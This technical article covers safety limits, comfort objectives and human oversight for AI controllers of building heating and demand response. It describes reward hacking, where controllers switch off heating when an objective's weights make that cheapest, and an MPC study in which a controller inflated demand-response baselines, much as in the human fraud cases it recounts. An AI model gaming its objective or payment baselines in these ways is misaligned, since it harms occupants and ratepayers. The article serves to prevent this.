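# Safety limits and human override for AI that controls energy demand and building climate

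## What these controllers do and how they can cause harm

Software controls the temperature in a growing number of buildings, which determines when heat pumps and air conditioners run and how much electricity they draw. The simplest systems consist of a timer and a thermostat. More advanced ones forecast the weather, electricity prices and occupants' habits, then choose the cheapest way to run the equipment. Heating, ventilation and air conditioning take about 38% of the energy that buildings use worldwide, according to *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026). Buildings that can shift their demand by a few hours are also useful to power grids. But a controller that minimises cost can meet its target at the expense of something its designers left out or gave too little weight, such as the warmth of a bedroom.

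### From the sensor to the grid operator

A local controller compares a thermometer's reading with a setpoint, the temperature it has to hold, and opens a valve or starts a compressor as needed. An ordinary thermostat is a local controller that switches the heating on when the room has cooled a fixed number of degrees below the setpoint, and off when the room reaches it. In larger buildings, local controllers adjust valves and fans continuously, and a building management system connects them to the sensors and the operators' screens.

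The supervisory controller is software that chooses the setpoints, usually every few minutes or once an hour, and leaves the local controllers to carry them out. Outside the building, the grid operator balances supply and demand. It sends the building prices or requests, often through a utility or a company that has signed up many customers.

AI can attach to this chain at several points. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that tune a local controller, replace it, work jointly with a planning program, or write setpoints and schedules from a level above it. The position matters for safety because a system that takes over the local controller's job also has to supply whatever protection that controller provided. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive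 Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two controllers in an occupied house in Indiana. Both could only send the thermostat a new setpoint each hour, in half-degree steps, and the manufacturer's own controls still ran the heat pump. By contrast, the controllers simulated in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) set the compressor's output directly every 15 minutes.

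### Planning, learning and language models

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the building to plan ahead. At each step, the program takes the measured temperature and the weather forecast and computes the series of heating commands that minimizes an objective, defined by the engineers, over the next day or so. It applies the first command, then plans again from fresh measurements, which corrects for small errors in the model. In the Indiana house, the objective was the sum of energy use, peak demand and a penalty for each degree and hour away from the occupants' preferred temperature. Over a month, MPC reduced the heat pump's energy use by 18.1% compared with a constant setpoint (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 30.9%).

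Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, typically the negative of the sum of energy cost and a penalty for uncomfortable temperatures. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues write that the software "maximises the reward exactly as written". Trial and error in an occupied building means cold rooms, so most developers train in a simulator first. Mulayim and colleagues used no simulator. Their RL controller began by imitating records of the house's earlier operation, then updated its settings during use. Its energy savings were 20.9% (2.6% to 38.3%), but it kept the house cooler and the occupants reported discomfort three times. The test does not establish which of the two methods saves more energy, because the intervals are wide and each method ran for only one month in one house. The methods also overlap, since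 this RL controller planned with a thermal model too.

Agents built on large language models work from text and sometimes images. They can combine sensor readings with manuals and plain-language complaints, which numerical methods handle badly, and return a recommendation or a setpoint. In their review, Neubauer and colleagues describe trials in a real office where a model received heat maps, sensor data and occupants' comments and issued setpoints over about seven and a half weeks, with a reported energy saving of 47.9%. However, such an agent may have no explicit cost function for an engineer to inspect, and Neubauer and colleagues also warn that a prompt alone cannot enforce limits on comfort or equipment.

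### One summer afternoon

Demand response means reducing or shifting electricity use in response to grid requests or prices. On a hot weekday, for example, the grid operator may expect a shortage between three and six in the afternoon. The utility notifies its enrolled customers at noon. From one o'clock, the supervisory controllers in their homes lower the cooling setpoint from 24 °C to 22 °C to cool the walls and furniture in advance. At three they raise it to 26 °C, so most compressors stop and demand falls within minutes.

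The houses then warm up at different rates. Poorly insulated ones may reach 26 °C within the hour, and their compressors then start again, which shrinks the reduction in demand before the event ends. At six the setpoints return to 24 °C and nearly every compressor starts at once. This surge, called the rebound, can itself be a problem.

Utilities run water heaters the same way, raising the tank temperature beforehand ("load-up") and lowering it during the peak ("shed"). Common commercial devices follow the utility's schedule or signal regardless of when the household showers. *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters* (Reyes Premer, Pergantis et al., 2025) cites a study of 191 customers in which around 40% reported cold water. Only two withdrew over comfort, and 80% said they were satisfied, chiefly because of the payments and the sense of helping the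 grid. Low drop-out rates are therefore weak evidence that customers had enough hot water.

### Extreme trade-offs and their causes

Every energy-saving controller trades a little comfort for a little money. In an extreme trade-off, the controller gives up nearly all of one valued thing for a gain in another, such as leaving a house unheated to save a few euros. This can happen without any malfunction. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls the general phenomenon reward hacking and notes that it often consists of software optimising its objective exactly as specified, where the specification does not match what the designers intended. Several different mistakes can cause extreme trade-offs, and they need different fixes.

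The objective may omit something. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the price of discomfort is set to zero and nothing in the objective ties the room to its setpoint. Engineers are less likely to forget temperature altogether than to forget humidity, the number of times a compressor starts, or the load on the local transformer. A measure that looks complete can also omit something. *Should Belgians Install an Advanced Energy Management System in Their Electrified Dwelling?* (2026) counts discomfort in Kelvin-hours, where one Kelvin-hour is one degree outside the permitted temperature band for one hour, and charges €5 for each one beyond the first 30 in a year. Thirty Kelvin-hours may be half a degree spread over 60 hours, which hardly anyone would notice, or five degrees below the band for six hours on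 one winter night.

The objective may also include comfort but give it too little weight. Comfort is then a soft constraint, which the controller may violate by accepting a penalty, and the weight sets the size of that penalty. Liebeskind and colleagues varied the weight in their simulation of a 192 m² home in Brussels. At low weights, the best plan under the objective was not to heat at all. That produced 2,390 Kelvin-hours of violation in a two-week test, or about seven degrees outside the comfort band on average. Their MPC controller began to heat somewhere between a weight of 0.070 and one of 0.107, so a small change in the weight determined whether the home was heated. A weight that works in one building may also fail in another. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for RL controllers across thousands of simulated buildings, reports that results are highly sensitive to the weights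 and that engineers often tune them by hand.

A balance between comfort and electricity cost that is sensible on ordinary days can fail during a price spike. The RL controller in Indiana had a reward that charged $3 for one degree of discomfort lasting one hour and $0.15 for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, so it was worth using up to 20 kWh to avoid one degree-hour. The calculation used a fixed electricity price. On a tariff that follows the wholesale market, an hour at $6 per kilowatt-hour would cut the 20 kWh to half a kilowatt-hour, and the same weight would favour letting the house get cold. The Belgian study has a similar threshold for electric cars. For shortfalls of up to 5% of battery capacity, it charges €0.50 per missing kilowatt-hour, a price chosen to reflect exceptionally expensive electricity. If electricity went above that price, leaving the car slightly short would be cheaper.

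Finally, a controller can have a sound objective but act on wrong information. *Protecting residential electrical panels and service through model predictive control* (2024) describes a forecasting model that predicted the general pattern of a house's heating needs but missed outliers caused by defrosting, when the house's heat pump melted the ice off its outdoor coil. That heat pump switched on electric backup heating at every defrost, and the highest stage of backup drew 80 amperes by itself, enough to put a 100-ampere household panel at risk. The researchers therefore had to predict defrosting separately.

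Sensors cause the same problem in a way that is harder to notice. If a thermometer next to a lamp reads 21 °C when the room is at 18 °C, the controller's logs will show perfect comfort. Changing the weights will not help, and only a second sensor or a complaint will reveal the fault.

### Who is harmed, and how fast

When a controller cuts heating or cooling, the indoor temperature changes over hours because the building's walls and contents store heat, but hot water can run out during a single shower. Thermostat programmes can also cause a different kind of harm by preventing people from undoing the change themselves. In 2022, a Colorado utility locked some customers' thermostats during hot weather.

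Equipment fails on a wider range of timescales. The trip curves in the household panel study show that a 100-ampere breaker can carry 115 amperes for up to five minutes without tripping, while 80 amperes sustained for three hours or more can trip it. A prolonged moderate load is therefore as much of a concern as a short peak, and a tripped main breaker shuts off the heating along with everything else. Frequent switching wears down burners and other machinery over months or years, shortening their life, and an objective that counts only energy does not account for this wear.

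When many devices act together, they strain the local network, meaning the cables and transformers that serve a street or district. A group of separately owned devices under one operator or algorithm is called a fleet. *Mean Field Control of Thermostatically Controlled Loads as Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2025) simulated water heaters facing a high price from eight in the morning until eight in the evening. The heaters stored heat before the price rose, mostly stayed off during the day, and by evening were so cool that most had to restart. Each heater was controlled to keep its own bill low, and together they moved the peak in demand to a new hour. A rebound like this builds within minutes, and an overloaded transformer heats up over the following minutes and hours.

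Supply on the electricity grid has to match demand from second to second. A large enough fleet of controlled devices can disturb that balance as soon as it switches on or off, well before control room operators understand what happened.

These speeds determine which protections can work. An occupant who feels cold has time to press a button, and an operator can often correct a building that is drifting out of range over an afternoon. Neither can react in time to a sudden loss of balance on the grid, and a breaker loaded well above its rating may trip within minutes. To prevent those harms, the limit has to be in place before the controller sends the command.

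### How far deployment has come by 2026

Some of these systems advise people, while others act on equipment. On the grid, the documented uses are mostly advisory. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, and quotes an expert who said that most "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". The Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new grid connections, according to Walton (2026) in *Machine Learning Curves*. Real-time use is getting closer. Larson (2026) writes in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy now funds AI tools to help manage grid operations and support operators as events unfold. Advice carries risks too, since operators who rely on a forecast that is too low may run short of power.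 Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a New York audit of utilities' AI use that cites risk in a "growing dependency".

AI already controls equipment directly in some buildings. Google, for example, moved years ago from AI recommendations for cooling its data centres to direct AI control. There is much less published evidence for ordinary buildings. A 2020 review by Wang and Hong, cited by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, found that only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning (RL) in building control included a test in a real building. For homes, Mulayim and colleagues found only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed RL field tests in total, and their own experiment added a month. Utilities also control thermostats and water heaters through demand response, but much of that equipment follows fixed schedules and simple signals.

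Language-model agents are at an even earlier stage. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies indexed by the end of March 2026. Four reached a pilot in a real building, none reported sustained operation, and the reviewers judged none ready for industry to adopt now. Their review excludes preprints and vendors' demonstrations, so it lags behind what engineers are building. Still, it shows that buyers have little public evidence to consult before letting such an agent control equipment.

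### The example house

A small invented house can illustrate most of these problems with numbers. It has one indoor temperature and one heat pump, and the season is winter.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Heat loss | 0.2 kW for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors |
| Heat storage | 3 kWh for each degree of indoor temperature |
| Heat pump | 3 units of heat for each unit of electricity |
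| Outdoor temperature | 0 °C |

The indoor temperature rises when the heat pump supplies more heat than the house loses, and falls when it supplies less. With T for the indoor temperature in °C, P for the heat pump's electric power in kW and time in hours:

3 × (change in T per hour) = 3 × P − 0.2 × T

The 3 on the left is the heat storage, and the 3 on the right belongs to the heat pump. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues present an equation of this form as the simplest useful description of a heated zone. Theirs has extra terms for sunshine and for heat from people and appliances, which the example house leaves out. The example also treats the heat pump's efficiency as constant, which is reasonable only because the outdoor temperature stays at 0 °C.

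## Writing the objective and deciding who may change it

If engineers leave something out of a controller's objective and do not protect it with a constraint, the controller can make it worse without penalty. For a heated building, the main decision is how to specify comfort, which engineers can do in two basic ways.

### Two ways to write comfort

Let discomfort be the number of degrees by which a room lies outside its permitted band, and zero inside the band. Added up over time, it gives Kelvin-hours. The soft formulation puts a price on discomfort:

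minimise the sum over all steps of (energy + w × discomfort)

The hard formulation keeps it out of the sum:

minimise the sum over all steps of energy, subject to discomfort = 0 in every step

The soft problem always has a solution, which depends on the weight w. The hard problem needs no weight, but it has no solution when the band is out of reach. Suppose a fault limits the heat pump in the example house to 1.2 kW of electricity, and the permitted band starts at 20 °C. The heat pump then delivers 3.6 kW of heat, enough to hold the house at 18 °C. No command can hold 20 °C, so a solver working on the pure hard formulation returns an error instead of a heating command. If nothing catches the error, the house gets no heat, even though the heat pump could have held it at 18 °C.

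One of several ways around this is an exact penalty, a soft constraint with a weight so large that the controller never gains by breaking the band. The penalty has to grow in proportion to the violation. Liebeskind and colleagues explain that above a threshold weight, the solution is the same as with a hard constraint whenever the hard constraint can be met. When it can't be met, the solution approaches the smallest possible violation as the weight grows. With the faulty heat pump, the controller runs the pump at full power and the house stays at 18 °C. Many controllers square the violation instead, which penalizes large violations disproportionately but the first tenth of a degree very little, so they give up a little comfort at any weight.

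A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that the software adjusts by itself while it trains an RL controller. After each round of training it computes:

new weight = old weight + step size × (estimated violation − permitted violation)

The weight on discomfort stays between zero and a cap. It rises when discomfort exceeds the permitted level and falls when discomfort is below that level. But if the permitted level is zero and some discomfort is unavoidable, the weight rises until it reaches the cap and stays there. The cap, which an engineer may have picked without much thought, then sets the balance between comfort and energy use.

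Strict priority ordering uses no weights. The program first finds the smallest possible violation of the most important requirement. Holding that result fixed, it does the same for the next requirement, and it minimises energy last, so no energy saving, however large, can justify a larger violation. The drawback is that the program will sacrifice any amount of a lower-ranked goal for a tiny improvement in a higher-ranked one. If room temperature ranks above compressor wear, it will start the compressor a hundred times to bring the room a hundredth of a degree closer to the required temperature. Adding a tolerance to each requirement, such as treating anything within a quarter of a degree as met, removes most of this problem.

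A Kelvin-hour budget fixes the amount of violation that is acceptable on average and lets the controller work out when to use it.

| Method | What the engineer sets | Result when the faulty heat pump cannot reach 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint alone | The band | No solution; some other rule has to act |
| Exact penalty | The band and a weight above the threshold | Full power, 18 °C |
| Lagrange multiplier | The band, the permitted violation and a cap | A weight that reached its cap in training; full power if the cap is high enough |
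| Strict priority ordering | The order of requirements | Full power, unless a higher-ranked requirement forbids it |
| Kelvin-hour budget | The permitted average violation | An overspend of up to 48 Kelvin-hours a day; a separate weight decides how hard the heat pump works |

In every row except the first, the optimiser relaxes the band when it has to. A hard formulation inside the optimiser is therefore weaker than a hard limit as defined here, which needs a separate check on each command.

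### One simulated house and twelve weights

Most comparisons of MPC with RL give each method a single formulation of comfort, so readers can't tell whether the method or the formulation caused the difference. Liebeskind and colleagues tested a soft and a hard formulation with both methods on the same simulated home in Brussels. For the soft formulation, they ran MPC and two RL algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), each at twelve weights between 0.02 and 2. For the hard formulation, they gave MPC an exact penalty with a weight of 1,000 and the two RL algorithms a Lagrange multiplier with a permitted violation of zero and a cap of 100. They trained every RL controller five times from different random starts.

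The comfort band was centred on 22.5 °C. Depending on the test, it extended 0.5 to 3 °C either side while the family was at home and 3 to 10 °C otherwise. The results below are averages over three two-week tests outside the summer, with the soft controllers set to their largest weight, 2.

| Controller | Energy (kWh per m²) | Violation (Kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
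| MPC, soft | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC, hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, soft | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, hard | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, soft | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG, hard | 2.76 | 12.7 |

The hard formulation used about 7% more energy in MPC and about 30% more in RL, and every hard controller still let the temperature leave its band. Some violation was unavoidable, because a test could begin with the house outside its band and the simulated house had no cooling. For the same reason, the multiplier ended at its cap of 100 in all ten Lagrangian training runs. The extra 30% therefore results from a weight of 100, and a different cap would have produced a different figure. DDPG trained with a fixed weight of 100 came within 2.5% of the energy use of its Lagrangian counterpart.

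At the lowest weights, the best plan was to leave the house unheated, as described earlier, with 2,390 Kelvin-hours of violation. Energy use changed mainly between weights of 0.05 and 0.4, where avoiding one Kelvin-hour took roughly 0.08 to 0.6 kWh, scaled to the home's 192 m². Above that range, each further Kelvin-hour took much more energy to avoid. Going from a weight of 2 to the hard formulation took about 13 kWh per Kelvin-hour avoided in MPC and about 75 kWh in DDPG. An engineer who insists on zero violation will use steeply increasing amounts of energy to avoid the last few Kelvin-hours, and may still not reach zero.

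At a weight of 2, the three algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy. For this house, the weight mattered more than the choice between MPC and RL, although buyers tend to argue more about that choice. The result comes from one house and one climate with perfect forecasts, and the researchers fitted the MPC's model to the same simulation it then controlled. The comparison with the conventional controller also slightly favors the three algorithms, because that controller had no advance notice of when the band would tighten, and half of its violation occurred in the two hours after such a change.

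The weight rarely has a strong justification. Liebeskind and colleagues report that Togashi's 2025 review of 79 studies of RL for heating and cooling found 68 different reward structures, with weights that the researchers had chosen by trial. Citing the same review, Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) add in *PIRS* that most of these rewards suit one problem and rarely transfer to other building types or climates. Two products that both "include comfort" may therefore have very different objectives.

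Including a comfort term in the reward does not ensure that a controller learns to keep people comfortable, as Zaregarizi and Yavari's own experiment shows. They trained controllers for five simulated homes with several rewards. After a short training, the reward for low energy use alone led to 20% more electricity use than simple rules and a 46% higher daily peak. A hand-made reward, with weights of 0.6 on energy, 0.2 on comfort and 0.2 on grid effects, led to 3% more electricity use and a 4% lower peak. However, the simulator did not report indoor temperatures, so the researchers used the outdoor temperature in the comfort term. They argue that the comparison is still fair because every reward had the same substitute. But the substitute put a fifth of the hand-made reward's weight on something the controllers could not influence. I think the grid term, which the energy-only reward lacked,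 explains the difference between the two results.

### The price at which the heating goes off

Keeping the example house one degree warmer takes 0.2 kW of heat. One Kelvin-hour of shortfall therefore saves 0.2 kWh of heat, or 0.067 kWh of electricity, worth €0.02 at €0.30 per kWh. If the engineer sets the discomfort weight at €0.10 per Kelvin-hour, the penalty for the shortfall is five times the saving, so the controller holds the house at 20 °C.

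The saving and the penalty balance when 0.067 kWh costs €0.10, which happens at €1.50 per kWh. If the price stays above that, every Kelvin-hour of cold lowers the total. Because the saving and the penalty grow in the same proportion, the gain continues however cold the house gets, and the best plan is to switch the heating off. The house then falls from 20 °C to 16.4 °C in three hours and to about 4 °C in a day. The same arithmetic gives the weight above which a penalty is exact, meaning that it works like a hard constraint. This threshold is €0.02 at €0.30 per kWh and €0.10 at €1.50, so a €0.10 penalty is exact at ordinary prices but stops being exact in a crisis that pushes the price above €1.50.

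For any house with a linear penalty, the highest safe price is:

weight × heat pump efficiency ÷ heat loss per degree

Heat pumps are less efficient in cold weather. If the heat pump delivered two units of heat for each unit of electricity instead of three, the highest safe price would drop from €1.50 to €1.00, and electricity is also likely to be more expensive during a cold spell. The length of the plan matters too, because the objective gives no value to warmth left in the walls at the end of the plan unless the engineer adds a term for it. A controller that plans 24 hours ahead stops heating the example house at about €1.20, while one that plans six hours ahead stops at about €0.49. Liebeskind and colleagues point to the same effect in their MPC, which needed a higher weight than the RL controllers before it heated at all.

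Short price spikes are different because the controller can postpone heating and buy the electricity later. Holding 20 °C through three hours at €0.60 per kWh takes 4 kWh and costs €2.40. Switching off costs €0.56 in discomfort and, if the house reheats quickly at €0.30 per kWh, about €1.09 in electricity. The controller therefore switches off at a price well below €1.50. This is ordinary demand response, and it does little damage because the spike is short. The danger comes from a long spike or several in a row.

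Several changes to the objective prevent a sudden loss of comfort as the price rises. With a squared penalty of €0.10, the steady shortfall is 0.1 degrees at €0.30, half a degree at €1.50 and two degrees at €6.00, so comfort declines gradually. The engineer can also cap the price used in the calculation, but the controller then responds less strongly when the grid is shortest of power. Counting kilowatt-hours instead of money stops prices from affecting the weight given to comfort, but it also removes any reason to shift demand. If a minimum temperature has strict priority, the controller can still respond to prices when the building is warmer than that minimum.

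Some controllers change the weight themselves. Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues built an RL controller whose weights on comfort and energy vary with the outdoor temperature. That could offset the loss of efficiency in cold weather, but the owner then has to approve the rule that produces the weight and the range it may cover, rather than one fixed number.

### Budgets in Kelvin-hours

A weight does not tell an occupant how cold the house will get. The link between the two is nonlinear and changes with the weather, the building and the equipment, as Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, point out. Their MPC controller takes the permitted violation as an input. Every 15 minutes it updates a running balance:

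balance = budget per step × number of steps − total violation so far

A surplus widens the temperature band, which allows more saving. When the surplus is gone, the controller plans for a band slightly narrower than the nominal one to leave a margin for forecast errors. With the published settings, each Kelvin-hour of surplus widens the band by about one degree, less that margin, up to one degree in simulation and half a degree in a real home.

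In the simulated Brussels house, a budget of 0.02 Kelvin-hours of comfort violation per step led to an average violation of 0.0198 over 20 runs with different sensor noise and forecast errors. A budget of 0.05 led to 0.0496. With the strongest noise and forecast errors, the larger budget led to only 0.043 and the runs varied more, because the cap stopped the controller from using its full budget. At the tightest budget, 0.005, the controller used 31.9% less energy than the simulator's default controller and had 36.2% less comfort violation.

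Shi and Jones then ran the controller in an occupied Swiss house for three six-day periods. With budgets of 0.015 and 0.030, the runs ended at 0.0145 and 0.0278. With a budget of 0.050, the run ended at 0.0284 because the weather was too mild to use up the rest. In the same house, ordinary soft MPC at three weights gave results ranging from 0.0057 to 0.0537. The weather differed between runs, so the field test can't firmly establish energy savings, but it does suggest that a resident can ask for a level of comfort and get roughly that level, at least over six days.

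Because the budget is still an average, it does not distinguish a long, slight shortfall from a short, deep one, and neither does the yearly allowance in the Belgian study. At 0.02 per step, it allows about 58 Kelvin-hours a month. The cap on widening keeps the planned shortfall shallow, so it needs as much attention as the budget. The balance also carries over indefinitely, so the controller can use a surplus from a mild autumn in January. A breakdown has the opposite effect. One day at 18 °C with the faulty heat pump would use up 25 days of the budget, and the controller would then run cautiously for weeks after the repair. Whoever sets the budget should also set a date for resetting the balance to zero.

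### Whose discomfort the average hides

Averaging over people causes more serious problems than averaging over time. In a fleet of 1,000 homes, a mean shortfall of 0.1 degrees could mean that every home is 0.1 degrees too cold, or that ten homes are 10 degrees too cold and the other 990 are fine. An objective that adds up discomfort gives both cases the same score. Squaring each home's shortfall before adding gives 10 for the even spread and 1,000 for the ten cold homes. This strongly favours the even spread, but a large enough saving could still outweigh the penalty for leaving ten homes cold.

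An optimiser that gives every home the same weight can concentrate the harm, because the homes that lose heat fastest go cold first. A neighbour of the example house with twice the heat loss saves twice as much electricity per Kelvin-hour, so its highest safe price is €0.75 instead of €1.50. If the price stays at €1.00, a fleet operator that uses the same €0.10 weight for both homes keeps the example house at 20 °C and switches off the neighbour's heating.

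Separate limits for each home, and for each room where the equipment allows it, prevent this. Shi and Jones simulated a two-room flat in which both rooms shared one heat pump. They gave the rooms budgets of 0.02 and 0.05, and the rooms stayed within them, at 0.0194 and 0.0491. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe another approach. It first generates a set of possible setpoints, none of which beats another on both comfort and energy, and then picks one by a social-welfare criterion. Somebody still has to choose between the best total and the best result for the coldest room. With either approach, the operator's reports should show the worst home and how long it stayed cold, next to the mean.

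### Payment for measured reductions

Demand response programmes often pay customers for reducing their electricity use during an event. Because unused electricity can't be metered, the programme estimates a baseline, the consumption expected without the event, and pays for the difference between the baseline and actual use. California's grid operator, for example, averages consumption over the ten most recent days without an event, according to *Online Learning for Incentive-Based Demand Response* (2023). A participant can increase the payment by using less during the event or by inflating the baseline, which means using more electricity beforehand.

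In the example house, using one extra kilowatt-hour in the relevant hours on each of ten ordinary days costs at most €3.00 at €0.30 per kWh. It adds one kilowatt-hour to the measured reduction at every later event, as long as the baseline doesn't change. If the programme pays €1.00 per kWh, the extra use is profitable from the fourth event on. The baseline stays the same while events follow one another closely, because the average excludes event days.

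*Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, describes how Rumford, a paper mill in Maine, did this. The mill normally made nearly all its own electricity. During the five days that set its baseline, it turned its generator down by 30 to 40 megawatts and bought the missing power from the grid, at an extra cost of $120,000. It then returned to normal operation and offered a "reduction" every working day, which kept the inflated baseline in place for six months. Electricity customers in New England paid $3.3 million for reductions that never occurred. Rumford agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return $2.8 million, but its bankruptcy cut the total payment to about $3 million. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud.

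Linde, an industrial gas company, worked out the timing more precisely. Its grid operator looked back 45 days to set the baseline. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) records that Linde settled on seven days of high consumption, which fixed the baseline for the next 38 event days. At that ratio, extra consumption pays for itself once the payment per megawatt-hour exceeds about 18% of the cost of a megawatt-hour. From 2020 the company ran some equipment solely to raise its consumption and vented the gases it produced. Linde agreed to return $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty, again without admitting or denying a violation. Utility Dive noted that this was the second recent case in that operator's programme, after a $27 million settlement with Big River Steel and its utility.

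No AI took part in these schemes, but a controller can arrive at the same plan without intent. *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines* (2019) comes closest to a direct demonstration. Its MPC program scheduled a battery for a customer who earned demand response payments. The program raised consumption in the relevant hours of ordinary days and cut it during events, and both changes were larger when the payment was $10 per kilowatt a month than when it was $2. The higher payment did not increase the share of baseline inflation in every month, because that share also depended on solar output and on how likely an event was.

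Whether a particular controller will do this depends on what its objective covers and over what period. An MPC controller that plans one day ahead, with no baseline in its model, cannot connect today's consumption with next week's payment. An RL controller that trains on months of data with the payment in its reward could learn the connection by trial and error. Innocent pre-cooling can look the same, because some programmes adjust the baseline to the customer's consumption in the hours just before an event, and cooling a house in advance raises that consumption.

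Programme designers have proposed remedies. *A Generalized Synthetic Control Method for Baseline Estimation in Demand Response Services* (2026) builds the baseline from comparable customers outside the programme, whose consumption the participant cannot influence. In *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (2019), customers report their own baseline, and the operator calls on them at random and penalises those it does not call, which limits what they can gain by exaggerating. The buyer of a controller can act sooner than programme designers by leaving the payment out of the objective until the operator announces an event. On ordinary days, the controller then minimises only the electricity bill, subject to comfort. The buyer can check whether this worked by comparing logs of consumption on ordinary days before and after enrolment.

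### The objective specification

All of these choices belong in one document that a person can read without opening the code. For the example house it could look like this, leaving aside how to choose the limits themselves:

| Entry | Example house |
|---|---|
| Protected quantities | Indoor temperature, from two sensors; current through the electrical panel; compressor starts |
| Priority order | Panel current, then minimum temperature, then compressor starts, then comfort and cost together |
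| Comfort weight | €0.10 per Kelvin-hour below the preferred temperature; valid up to €1.20 per kWh with a 24-hour plan |
| When limits conflict | Keep to the panel limit, heat as much as it allows, alert the resident and the installer |
| Owner | The resident for temperatures, the installer for equipment |
| Approval of changes | The resident agrees to any lower temperature or weight; a second engineer checks the arithmetic |
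| Review triggers | New tariff, price above €1.00, new heat pump or insulation, new occupant, complaint of cold, software update |

The entry for each protected quantity should list the sensor that measures it, because a comfort term based on the wrong temperature won't protect the occupants. The electrical panel comes first in the priority order because a tripped main breaker also stops the heating. The entry on conflicts covers days like the one with the faulty heat pump, when the program can't satisfy every limit at once. Without that entry, the outcome would depend on how the solver handles a problem with no solution.

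The owner is a named person who answers for the result, even when a contractor runs the system. Rumford's managers repeatedly asked their consultant whether the plan was legitimate, accepted the assurance and let the consultant's firm handle daily participation, but the mill still faced the penalty. In the Linde case, FERC's enforcement staff also held the local utility responsible because Linde had taken part in the market through it, and the utility returned $7.7 million. A building owner who enrols through an intermediary should expect similar questions about who approved what.

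A building's occupants, or someone accountable to them, should set its temperature limits. Shi and Jones adjusted the minimum temperature in the Swiss house after residents gave feedback that they accepted a lower temperature when the sun was shining. A manager whose targets depend on energy savings should not be able to reduce the weight given to comfort without someone else's approval.

The approval rule has to cover every edit that can change behaviour, including edits that do not look like changes to the objective. Shortening the plan from 24 hours to six cuts the highest safe price in the example house by more than half. Raising the cap on a Lagrange multiplier, switching to a new price feed or changing the baseline method can matter just as much. In MPC, a new weight takes effect at the next step, so anyone who can edit the configuration file can in effect turn off the heating. In RL,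 the weight is built into the trained controller, so changing it produces a new controller that needs its own tests. For a language-model agent, the prompt serves as part of the objective, so edits to it need the same approval.

Review triggers catch cases where the numbers in the specification become unsuitable even though nobody has edited it. This can happen when an hourly tariff replaces a fixed one, a family with a baby moves in, or an ageing heat pump loses efficiency. The software can watch for some of these changes, for example by comparing each day's highest price with the limit in the specification and alerting the owner before the heating switches off.

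## Choosing hard limits for people and equipment

The specification for the example house ranks a minimum temperature just below the electrical panel but gives no number for it. The engineer sets that number the same way as every other hard limit, starting by listing the ways the controller could injure someone or break something. For each hazard, the engineer picks a physical quantity a sensor can measure, takes a limit from health or engineering evidence, adds a margin for sensor and model errors, and names the person responsible for the limit.

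Choosing which quantity to limit takes some care, because the most convenient sensor may be in the wrong place. *Wireless Temperature, Relative Humidity and Occupancy Monitoring System for Investigating Overheating* describes a dwelling whose two bedrooms often passed 30 °C in summer, while the living room and kitchen stayed cooler. A limit based on the living room thermostat would have missed the overheating in the bedrooms. *Water Heater Type, Temperature Setting, Operational Conditions, and Insulation Affect Ecological Niches* reports a similar problem in a hot-water tank with its upper heating element at 66 °C and its lower one at 52 °C. A sensor near the top would have shown a safe temperature, but the bottom 30 cm stayed at temperatures that carry a very high risk of growth of *Legionella*, bacteria that can cause a fatal pneumonia.

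### Starting values

The usual reference for cold is the World Health Organization's housing guidelines, WHO (2018). Health Canada's *Guidance on upper indoor temperature limits* (2026) gives a recent figure for heat. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) covers hot-water storage in *Managing legionella in hot and cold water systems* and tap temperature in *Hot and cold water systems*. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes a ventilation standard for homes (62.2) and guidelines for data centres, whose temperature ranges appear in ASHRAE Journal (2022). Frost and compressor limits depend on the equipment, so the table gives common settings, but the manufacturer's manual takes precedence.

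| Hazard | Quantity to measure | Starting limit | Source | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Air temperature in the coldest occupied room | At least 18 °C | WHO | Resident or landlord |
| Heat | Air temperature in the hottest bedroom | At most 26 °C | Health Canada | Resident or landlord |
| Stale air and damp | Flow of outdoor air | 0.15 litres per second per m², plus 3.5 for each occupant (bedrooms plus one) | ASHRAE 62.2 | Ventilation designer |
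| *Legionella* | Water temperature low in the tank and at the tap | 60 °C stored; 50 °C at the tap within a minute, 55 °C in healthcare | HSE | Landlord or building manager |
| Frost | Temperature of the coldest pipe or heating coil | About 5 °C in rooms, 3 °C behind a coil | Common settings | Installer |
| Compressor damage | Time since the last start and stop | Often 3 to 5 minutes' rest and 5 to 10 minutes' running | Manufacturer | Installer |
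| Server overheating | Air temperature at the server inlet | 18 to 27 °C; 18 to 22 °C for dense air-cooled servers | ASHRAE Journal | Data centre operator |

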